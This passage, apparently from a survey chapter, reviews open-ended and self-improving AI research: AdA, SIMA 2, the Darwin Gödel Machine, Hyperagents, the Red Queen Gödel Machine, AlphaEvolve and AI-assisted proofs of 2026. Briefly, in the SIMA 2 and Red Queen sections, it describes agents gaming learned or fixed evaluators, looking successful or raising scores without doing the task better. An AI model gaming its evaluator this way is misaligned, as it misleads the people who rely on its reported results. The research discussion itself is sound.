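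DeepMind's next agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), had to learn during the test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand for combining objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules were hidden, so the agent had to experiment. It got several trials at each task, and the world reset between trials, but the agent kept its memory. Its parameters stayed fixed during tests, so any improvement between trials came from what it remembered.

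The enlarged XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Bauer and colleagues drew a pool of 25 billion by pairing 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. To choose among them, the training program estimated the agent's *regret* on a task, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. Regret is a better guide than difficulty because an impossible task has zero regret, since even a perfect player would score nothing. Nobody knows the best possible score on most tasks, so the program relied on substitutes such as errors in the agent's predictions. It kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates and trained the agent only on those. It also kept testing random tasks from the pool, and when one had a higher estimate than the lowest in the archive, the program replaced the lowest task with it.

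Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator and on others designed by hand. Given more trials, it improved on over 80% of the held-out tasks. On 30 of the hand-designed tasks, it improved from trial to trial about as quickly as human players did. The players reported a lag in the game that may have lowered their scores. AdA could not solve a task that required using one object to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, which suggests that AdA's abilities depended heavily on what the generator tended to produce.

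Larger agents did better after the same number of training steps. Bauer and colleagues varied the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and the gains were greatest on the tasks where agents did worst. But the largest agent was not always the best choice once computation was taken into account. A 265-million-parameter agent that learned from scratch even did worse than one with 23 million, and overtook it only when it began by imitating a trained agent of the smaller size.

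Agents that trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks also scored higher on unseen tasks than agents of the same size that trained on 200 million, and the larger agents gained more. Bauer and colleagues think large agents are especially prone to overfitting a small pool, which means learning its particular tasks instead of general skills. Simple tasks could also limit how much agents gained from being larger, no matter how many tasks there were.

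### Many tasks, few kinds of task

According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA's novelty for a human observer began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to limits on the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network.

AdA ran short of new kinds of task, even though it never tried most of the tasks in its pool. The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, and one trial takes at least 75, so it trained on at most about 1.3 billion trials. The pool held 25 billion tasks, and XLand allows 10⁴⁰. Two arrangements of the same cubes, spheres and rules count as different tasks, but an agent that has learned to explore, carry and combine things finds little new in the second. Similarly, a POET agent that can cross one gap learns little from another of nearly equal width. The number of possible tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long a system will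 stay open-ended. It is harder to say how much of the plateau was due to the network, since a larger agent might have found more to learn in the same tasks.

Better selection doesn't remove this limit. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that chooses the level and the opponent as a pair. The level and the opponent that each have the highest average regret on their own may not form the pair from which the agent can learn most. MAESTRO makes better use of the levels a generator can produce, but it doesn't add new kinds of level.

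### Learned world models

World models, which are neural networks that learn to predict what follows from an action, can provide a wider range of worlds. A good enough one can act as the simulation. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene from a written description or an image, so nobody has to list the possible obstacles first. A player can move through the scene in real time with a keyboard and mouse.

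*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that can play in such scenes and in commercial video games. The agent is a version of Gemini, the company's foundation model, that sees the screen and operates the keyboard and mouse. Unlike POET's walkers, which learned without human examples, SIMA 2 was trained mostly on recordings of people playing. Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to replace these recordings, as two Gemini models without the game training succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks.

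SIMA 2 can then keep learning in an unfamiliar game without further human examples. One Gemini model looks at the scene and sets a task that the agent can probably achieve. After SIMA 2 attempts the task, Gemini scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent trains on its own scored attempts. The task-setting model can use earlier results to focus on weak skills, much as POET's filter and AdA's archive did.

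The SIMA Team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in the training data. They first fixed the list of tasks to see whether the scoring alone could drive improvement. Over successive rounds, the agent's scores rose above 50 across the whole list and exceeded human players' scores on some tasks. The team also report that SIMA 2 learned new skills when Gemini set the tasks, and that it improved itself in scenes from Genie 3. Even without this practice, it did well in those scenes, particularly at finding its way to a given place.

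This loosens but doesn't remove the limit that stopped POET and AdA. The variety of worlds now depends on what Genie learned from its training data, and it is unclear how many kinds of challenge that covers. The SIMA Team write that their agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly". Testing that claim would require a very long run and a count of newly solved challenges, like the count that revealed the original POET's plateau.

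Learned worlds also make success harder to verify. XLand's software tracks the position of every object and can check exactly whether a goal has been met. SIMA 2's scoring model uses only the video, and the team adjusted the model's instructions to match human preferences on a small set of examples. An agent trained on these scores might learn to look successful instead of succeeding, and it would get no credit for an achievement that the scoring model failed to recognise.

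Learning in new worlds can also weaken older abilities. After its game training, SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team call these reductions modest, but an agent that kept learning in new worlds would have to prevent them from accumulating.

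## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

Agents in POET, AdA and SIMA 2 could learn skills such as jumping or exploring, but the programs that trained them stayed as their designers wrote them. Other researchers let an agent edit its own code, hoping that a better agent would also be better at making the next improvement.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest version of this idea, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help.

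The machine starts with two components. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. This second component generates possible rewrites of the code and tries to prove that making one now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher too.

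If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so a proof has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite with such a proof is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

This guarantee means the machine must ignore some useful changes, even with unlimited computing power. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these can include statements that a change would help. A real machine would also miss changes whose proofs take too long to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for current AI, so they replaced the proof with a test. For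 example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent built on one language model but hinder an agent built on another, and nobody can derive the outcome from axioms.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the Python code that sets the agent's prompts, its tools and the order in which it does things. The model stays frozen, so only the scaffold can change. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The DGM then repeated four steps 80 times.

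1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM draws an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. **Edit.** A separate reasoning model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
3. **Test.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it attempts about 50 more, and in one of the two experiments the strongest agents went on to 200.
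4. **Store.** If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) gives the weight for choosing an agent as a parent as σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where s is the agent's score, c is its number of children, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the stronger agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to become parents. No agent's weight reaches zero, so a weak agent can still become a stepping stone, as POET's easier terrains did.

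Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source Python projects, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best descendant 50.0%, measured on subsets of up to 200 tasks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that the search had partly fitted its agents to the tasks it tested them on.

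The improvements were the kind a human programmer might make. Agents learned to view a file by line numbers and replace a particular passage instead of rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

Some of these changes also helped other models. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the first SWE-bench scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality too.

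### Where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the DGM that lacked one of its components. Polyglot scores are for the 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

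The version without an archive always builds on its latest agent, even when the last edit made it worse. Letting it return to the best agent so far added 16.7 points on SWE-bench, and letting it sometimes build on weaker agents added another 10.3. The 10.3-point gain is the better test of open-ended search, because keeping a copy of the best version is standard engineering practice. Both gains are uncertain, since the public logs contain only one run per benchmark for each version they cover.

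The third row of the table concerns self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues think the full DGM did better than the version with a fixed editor because its agents became better at editing themselves. Rong He looked for evidence of this in the public logs. The DGM usually bases each edit on one of the parent's failed tasks, picked at random. If agents learn from the failure they see, the edit should repair that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, the task shown was repaired 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. The test would very probably have detected a doubling of the repair rate.

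A typical DGM edit on SWE-bench repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. Rong He simulated the search using edits that sometimes helped and sometimes did harm, but had no effect on average. Selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51%, almost exactly what the DGM achieved. Without an archive, the best simulated score was 24%, compared with 23% in the real run. Because the simulation took its settings from the same logs, it shows that selection among undirected edits could explain the results, but it can't rule out other explanations. The repair test would also miss an edit that helped with all failures equally.

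Rong He found no sign that better agents made better edits. But agents that edited themselves produced more working children. Zhang and colleagues report that 51.3% of the DGM's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. Over 80 attempts, that is about 41 usable agents instead of 26. Self-editing may therefore have provided more working agents to select from without making each working edit more valuable, which would be a weaker effect than recursive self-improvement.

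Later systems give the editing agent more information. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let agents on different branches share their logs and code changes. Their system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for a DGM-style search that produced about as many agents. Both searches switched to a stronger language model partway through, so the comparison is fair, but part of the total rise from 20.0% is due to the new model. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also reports gains from comparing agents across the archive before each edit.

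### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

The DGM's agents could not change the reasoning model's instructions for analysing failures and proposing improvements, which were specific to coding. The DGM also relied on the fact that editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that became better at coding should also become better at editing its own code. The same would not necessarily be true of an agent that became better at writing poetry.

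In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The meta agent can consult all earlier agents and their results. The resulting system, DGM-Hyperagents, keeps the DGM's archive and its general way of choosing parents.

Hyperagents tested its system on two tasks besides coding. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which favours jumping over standing tall.

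Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, with 100 rounds per run. The table gives median scores on the final test, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
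| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The intervals are wide because there were only five runs. With so few, the standard interval for a median extends from the worst run to the best. If the intervals were calculated this way, the best paper-review run without an archive scored 0.560 and the worst run of the full system scored 0.590. On the robot task, the corresponding scores were 0.348 and 0.355. Every run of the full system therefore beat every run without an archive, but the true gap could be far smaller than the difference between the medians.

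The first agent scored zero in paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format. Even random guesses at a yes-or-no question would otherwise often have been right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning this format. Without the archive, the median score was zero, so at least three of the five runs scored zero, while the best run learned the format and came close to the full system's range. The difference between 0.710 and 0.0 therefore partly reflects how reliably each version learned to format its answers. The robot scores are less affected, because the first agent sometimes wrote a usable reward function and averaged 0.060.

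The most demanding comparison, in the last row of the table, is with a DGM whose instructions people rewrote for each task. It performed nearly as well as DGM-Hyperagents, and the differences were not statistically significant. The editable procedure thus saved human work but did not clearly produce better results.

A transfer test gave stronger evidence that the meta agents had learned something general. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the paper-review and robot runs and had them improve an agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. After 50 rounds the median score had risen from 0.0 to 0.630, whereas the original meta agent produced a median gain of 0.0. Transferring the meta agent alone gave almost the full benefit (0.620), while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The transferred meta agents had built tools to track performance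 and a memory of what earlier edits had done. In one note there, a meta agent recorded that an edit had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything, and suggested stricter criteria.

This experience seems to have helped the system improve sooner more than it raised the score the system could eventually reach. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on the grading task for 200 rounds, it reached 0.640 with the transferred agents and 0.610 from scratch, but the difference was not significant. The grading scores also started at zero because of the format problem, so the researchers tried starting the system with a grader that people had designed. The system raised that grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

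### What the fixed model and tasks leave open

The archive experiments give limited evidence that a search needs to keep earlier agents. A search that never returns to them does badly, and one that also tries weaker parents can do better than one that always edits the best agent. But each search aimed for a high score on a benchmark someone had chosen, with a maximum of 100%. An archive can help a search reach a fixed goal like this even if the whole system isn't open-ended. The experiments also don't test whether ordinary training of a larger model could reach the same scores, or whether either approach leads to superhuman ability in general.

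Zhang and colleagues note similar limits to the Hyperagents results. The tasks, language models and scoring stayed fixed, and the rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments. They write that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

An agent can keep improving even if its model is frozen. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) assume that a frozen model limits how high an agent can score. If the agent scores 0.2 and the maximum is 1, its future gains can't total more than 0.8, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. But the paper argues that new tools can widen the range of changes the agent can make before it reaches that limit. For example, an agent might write a script that tests parts of a program separately, and then be able to check repairs it previously couldn't. The DGM's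 transfer to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this idea, since the same model solved three times as many tasks with the evolved scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose holding the model fixed and adding tools one at a time, but they have not run this experiment.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a more basic limit on agents that rewrite themselves. It treats everything an agent can consult, such as a database or an unchanging language model, as a fixed resource. Some yes-or-no problems can be solved by a program that uses this resource and always finishes with the right answer. An agent restricted to the same resource can't add to this set of problems by rewriting itself, even if it also rewrites its own improver.

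The proof uses one program, with access to the resource, that simulates the agent step by step, including every rewrite. If the agent always finishes with the right answer, so does the simulation, which means the problem was already in the set. Self-editing therefore can't produce a general solution to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop.

Lu emphasizes that the theorem does not limit practical improvement. The theorem ignores time and memory, so an agent that cut a calculation from a million years to a minute would still be in the original set. An agent can also keep storing answers and become faster on more and more questions without leaving the set. Improvements within the set could include most of what people want from a superhuman AI.

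Some information can only come from outside the agent. Suppose a person secretly chooses yes or no, and nothing else the agent can observe depends on the choice. No amount of self-editing will reveal the answer, but one truthful message from the person will. An agent that runs experiments or questions people is using more than its original resource, so Lu's accounting has to include whatever it learns from them. Even if the agent's language model is frozen, its resources aren't necessarily fixed, because the environment can keep supplying information. This fits Zhu and Van Roy's argument that lasting improvement can depend on a continuing supply of useful information. It doesn't follow that the agent must rewrite its own code to obtain that information.

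### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The DGM and Hyperagents also kept their evaluators fixed. Selecting agents by score can favour those that raise the score without doing the task better, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no ready-made test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

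The search runs in periods called epochs. Within each epoch, a single frozen evaluator grades every agent, so the scores remain comparable. Meanwhile, the search evolves new evaluators and compares them with reference judgments, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. If a new evaluator does better than the current one, it replaces it at the start of the next epoch, and the system erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator. The system can also reward new evaluators for rejecting work that the old one wrongly accepted. The reference judgments and the program that runs the search stay fixed, which keeps the evaluators from drifting towards whatever the agents produce.

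Iacob and colleagues compared this with a version of Hyperagents that had frozen evaluators and a more efficient search. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the evolving system solved 82.1% of held-out tasks and the comparison system solved 75.0%. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The unmodified model solved 68.8% at low effort and 83.0% at high effort, so in this test the evolved scaffold gave about the same benefit as letting the model reason for longer. On Polyglot, the evolving system had a smaller lead over the comparison system, 71.7% to 69.9%.

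In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those from the comparison system. The search for the best writer used about five times as much computation as the comparison system, but another evolved writer reached 38.8% with nearly the same amount as the comparison system. Acceptance rose with all four reviewers, from 1% to 5% with the strictest and from 64% to 86% with the most lenient. No humans reviewed the papers, so the result shows only that the writers became better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some they had not trained against.

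The evolved proof writer also had the highest average score, 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system for olympiad problems. But only 48.3% of its proofs were fully correct, compared with 55.0% for the human-designed system. Its lead in average score disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left their own evolved grader off the panel, and all these differences are small relative to the statistical error.

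## Whether scaling current models is enough: the mathematical discoveries of 2026

The coding agents that rewrote their own scaffolds ran on language models whose parameters never changed. Developers also keep making the models larger, which might lead to superintelligence without any open-ended system. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility seriously. In 2026, AI systems solved several of the best-known problems in mathematics, which provides some evidence on whether scaling is enough.

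### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could all contribute at once:

- **Scaling:** developers use more computation, larger models and more data.
- **New paradigms:** researchers extend or replace the present way of training models.
- **Collectives:** many human-level agents divide up problems, as the staff of a company do.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

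The case for scaling draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods able to use more computation tend to outperform others in the end. If intelligence is largely a search through possible explanations and plans, more computation produces more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept this in theory but point out that blind search fails even in chess. A strong chess program examines relatively few positions because it has good shortcuts for deciding which ones to ignore. Such shortcuts can also limit a system, because it will not find a solution that they rule out. Extra computation then helps less and less, and the system needs a better method.

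Genewein and colleagues think that scaling up models trained on human text would not be enough even for AGI, and they cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. But scaling can also mean spending more on everything, including simulations and data that models generate for themselves. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether scaling up "open-ended search and self-improvement processes" would be enough for ASI.

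A system scaled up in this broader sense might itself be open-ended, so the two DeepMind papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. Hughes and colleagues predicted that training on passive data alone would plateau, and Genewein and colleagues also expect it to fall short. The remaining disagreement is about whether any single system has to keep learning, or whether enough copies of a finished model could achieve the same result together. Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether copies could do this. Human organizations benefit from different kinds of specialist, whereas today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and copies of one model might all miss the same idea.

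Recursive improvement can also happen without changing any model or code. An AI might write a proof, a software tool or a set of notes that saves a later AI some effort. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture and note that some people would call it continual learning. By that definition, a model with fixed weights is still learning if the collection of earlier work it can use keeps growing.

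### What the theory of ideal intelligence supports

The theoretical support for scaling comes from AIXI, the ideal agent. Each of its hypotheses about the world is a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and each extra bit in a program halves its initial weight. After seeing 010101, for example, AIXI gives most weight to short programs that keep repeating 01, but some to longer ones that later switch to another pattern. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across all the programs that fit what it has seen.

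This rule leads AIXI to explore without any bonus for novelty. Suppose one slot machine always pays 5, and another has a one in four chance of always paying 10 and otherwise always pays nothing. Trying the second machine once yields 2.5 less on average than playing the first. If it pays 10, each later turn brings in 5 more, so the average gain is 1.25 per later turn. AIXI would therefore try the second machine if more than two turns remained afterwards. One try reveals what that machine always pays, so AIXI never explores these machines again.

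A language model resembles the predictive part of AIXI. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. Better prediction is also better compression, because text with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and four bits for 1/16. To compress text from many sources, a model has to learn the regularities behind them. Genewein and colleagues therefore see training on internet text as a limited approximation of AIXI's universal predictor. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that the predictor could take over most of what AIXI does. Adding search and planning to a very good predictor might then produce a very general agent.

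They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Brute-force approximations of AIXI need enormous increases in computation for each modest gain. The theory shows that there is an ideal to approximate, but not how much computation a neural network would need to get close to it.

The comparison with AIXI also supports the case for continued learning. AIXI updates its beliefs for as long as it runs, so Genewein and colleagues say its proper counterpart is a training method rather than a finished model. They list continual learning among the clear weaknesses of current systems, along with very long tasks and robust planning. They add that the benefit of giving a current model more time to think levels off fairly quickly. Training data that records what experts did also often leaves out what they knew at the time and what would have happened if they had acted differently, and an agent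 may have to act for itself to find out.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. A user gives it a starting program and a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from an archive and shows them to a language model, which writes changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the new program, and may add it to the archive. The archive keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. But AlphaEvolve's programs are candidate solutions to the user's problem, and the agent itself stays the same.

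AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Genewein and colleagues also mention its improvements to circuits in production chips, and they count AlphaEvolve as evidence that a language model used within a search can find solutions beyond its training data.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered. Results became worse when the model had to start from the same initial program every time, and when the system used only a smaller language model. Scale and the archive both helped, so it is misleading to treat them as rival explanations. Neither affects the scoring function, so although AlphaEvolve can find solutions that surprise its users, it can't judge whether they set the right goal.

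### The Riemann hypothesis

In his 1859 hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which its value is zero) lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

Anthropic asked its AI, Claude, to prove the hypothesis, and announced a partial result in August 2026. Claude failed to prove it but improved the known results about how many zeros lie on the line. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 subordinate copies vet its approaches, while its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of the approaches to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

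The full proof came in November, and a person contributed far more to it. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had worked with Claude on related problems for months. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on functions that vanish several times at the same point, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where Stepanov's argument might carry over. He and Claude then imitated repeated vanishing with theta lifts, an existing tool that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed linking about √X of them in a chain to deal with the primes up to X, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Much of the mathematics from there on was beyond Alpöge's expertise.

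The proof consists entirely of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and it passed several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who ran a separate check, explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

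### Four-dimensional spheres and quantum speed-ups

The Poincaré conjecture began as a question Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 about three-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians later extended it to other dimensions and distinguished a continuous version from a smooth one, because two spaces can match continuously, which allows creases, without matching smoothly. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), by the website Go Check Yourself, Stephen Smale settled dimensions five and above in 1961, Michael Freedman settled the continuous version in dimension four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman settled dimension three in 2002–2003. That left the smooth version in dimension four, the question of whether every smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly.

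In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model produced six papers that presented "exotic" spheres as counterexamples to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a public build in which Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also give an argument that there are infinitely many.

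The model reached its answer through two arguments, one of which followed a human research programme. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, points out that this argument uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich in earlier papers. The other argument uses monopoles, a tool from physics. The Lean proof covers only the monopole argument, and Morrison has started a public project to formalize the lasagna module argument.

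Genewein and colleagues also mention Turturean's AI-assisted proof, formalized in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, on problems without special structure, quantum computers have only a limited advantage over ordinary ones for most inputs. If a quantum algorithm solves such a problem by looking up a small number of entries in an unknown table, an ordinary algorithm can usually get nearly the same answer with only moderately more look-ups.

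It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff steered the work on exotic spheres, or how Turturean and the AI divided theirs. There is also no detailed account of how developers trained each model. If developers followed their usual practice and froze the parameters after training, the models did not change as they worked. They could still build on earlier attempts through notes, files and finished pieces of proof. In Alpöge's case, a person also learned and remembered throughout.

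### What the proofs imply about training

The discoveries came much sooner than many people had expected. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The discoveries show that models built largely from human text can produce more than minor results.

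The plateau forecast of 2024 was only about scaling on passive data, and the models of 2026 almost certainly went through a great deal of reinforcement learning as well. The systems also search through many attempts and get feedback from Lean. Their success neither refutes nor confirms the forecast, because the proofs don't show how far training on text alone would have gone.

Supporters of open-ended learning could cite the proofs as evidence for their view, because reinforcement learning is a kind of experience in which a model practises on millions of problems and learns from its own mistakes, not just from human writing. But Hughes and colleagues meant a system that continually adapts to what it has already produced, and practising for a limited period on tasks that developers set falls well short of that. The August attempt also suggests how far search can go without further training,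 since a model can discard 650 ideas and keep the useful ones that remain without changing its parameters.

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations better than another famous proof. Researchers could give a model trained only on text, and a copy that had also gone through reinforcement learning, the same unsolved problems, tools and amount of computation. The comparison would be slightly unfair to the first model because it would not have learned to use a long search well. Even so, a small difference would be evidence against the need for experience, and a large one would be evidence for it. Adding a third copy that kept learning during the search would test whether continued learning is necessary.

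The amount of human guidance also varied. Torres summarizes a report in Quanta Magazine that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. AI can therefore produce new mathematics with very little help. Work on the Riemann hypothesis produced a partial result in August under light supervision and a full proof in November under expert guidance. The guidance may have been essential, but Claude may also have improved in between, and nobody ran the November project without Alpöge.

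People chose all three problems, and a machine could check the answers, so the proofs are limited evidence. They still show that a system can surpass the best human mathematicians on problems of the highest difficulty without inventing problems of its own. This supports the possibility that human data and reinforcement learning could produce a system that is superhuman task by task. The proofs are also relevant to the stricter definition of ASI, which compares a system with an entire research field. Mathematicians had worked on Riemann's problem for 167 years, but never as one coordinated team, and a person and an AI solved it together.

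It is much less clear whether the same methods would work in other fields. Williams raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers, and developers can use those checks in both training and search.

### The vocabulary gap

Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that two gaps separate current AI from open-ended intelligence. They published the paper in July, before the largest of these results, so the autumn results are a test of their argument.

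Cao and Yang's "vocabulary gap" is the difficulty of inventing new concepts instead of recombining old ones. "Entropy" and "gene", for example, let scientists describe patterns they previously could not express. Cao and Yang say that current models inherit such concepts from their training data. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model trained without any mathematics. They doubt that any current system would come up with the idea of number and keep it for later use.

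They also define precisely when a new concept is worth having. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to a task f that a search can find within a fixed budget, or infinity if it finds none. L′(f) is the same length once the new concept is available, and L(π) is the length of the concept's own definition. The concept has to meet two conditions over a family of tasks:

- **Compression:** L(π) + ΣL′(f) < ΣL(f).
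- **Feasibility:** for some of the tasks, L(f) is infinite but L′(f) is finite.

Suppose a definition takes 50 lines and shortens each proof that uses it from 100 lines to 60. It increases the total for a single proof from 100 lines to 110, but reduces the total for ten proofs from 1,000 lines to 650. If the definition also brings a previously unreachable theorem within the budget, it meets both conditions.

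Taken literally, though, the definition is too broad. Whenever a task starts out unsolvable, the right-hand side of the first condition is infinite, so any concept that makes the whole family solvable passes, however long its definition. Even the entire 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis could count as one "concept", from which the hypothesis follows in one line. Cao and Yang clearly don't intend this, since they say a concept must be useful on more than one problem. Measuring the compression only on tasks other than the one that prompted the concept would avoid this.

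By that stricter measure, the autumn's results do little to close the vocabulary gap. One of the two arguments about exotic spheres relies on lasagna modules, which humans invented. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used an approach called forcing that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres mentions, says the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

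Recombination can still achieve a great deal. In March, according to Williams, Tao said that a proof of the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Recombination could be expected to provide such a connection. A larger search budget can also make up for a missing concept by letting a system find solutions far longer than a person would write.

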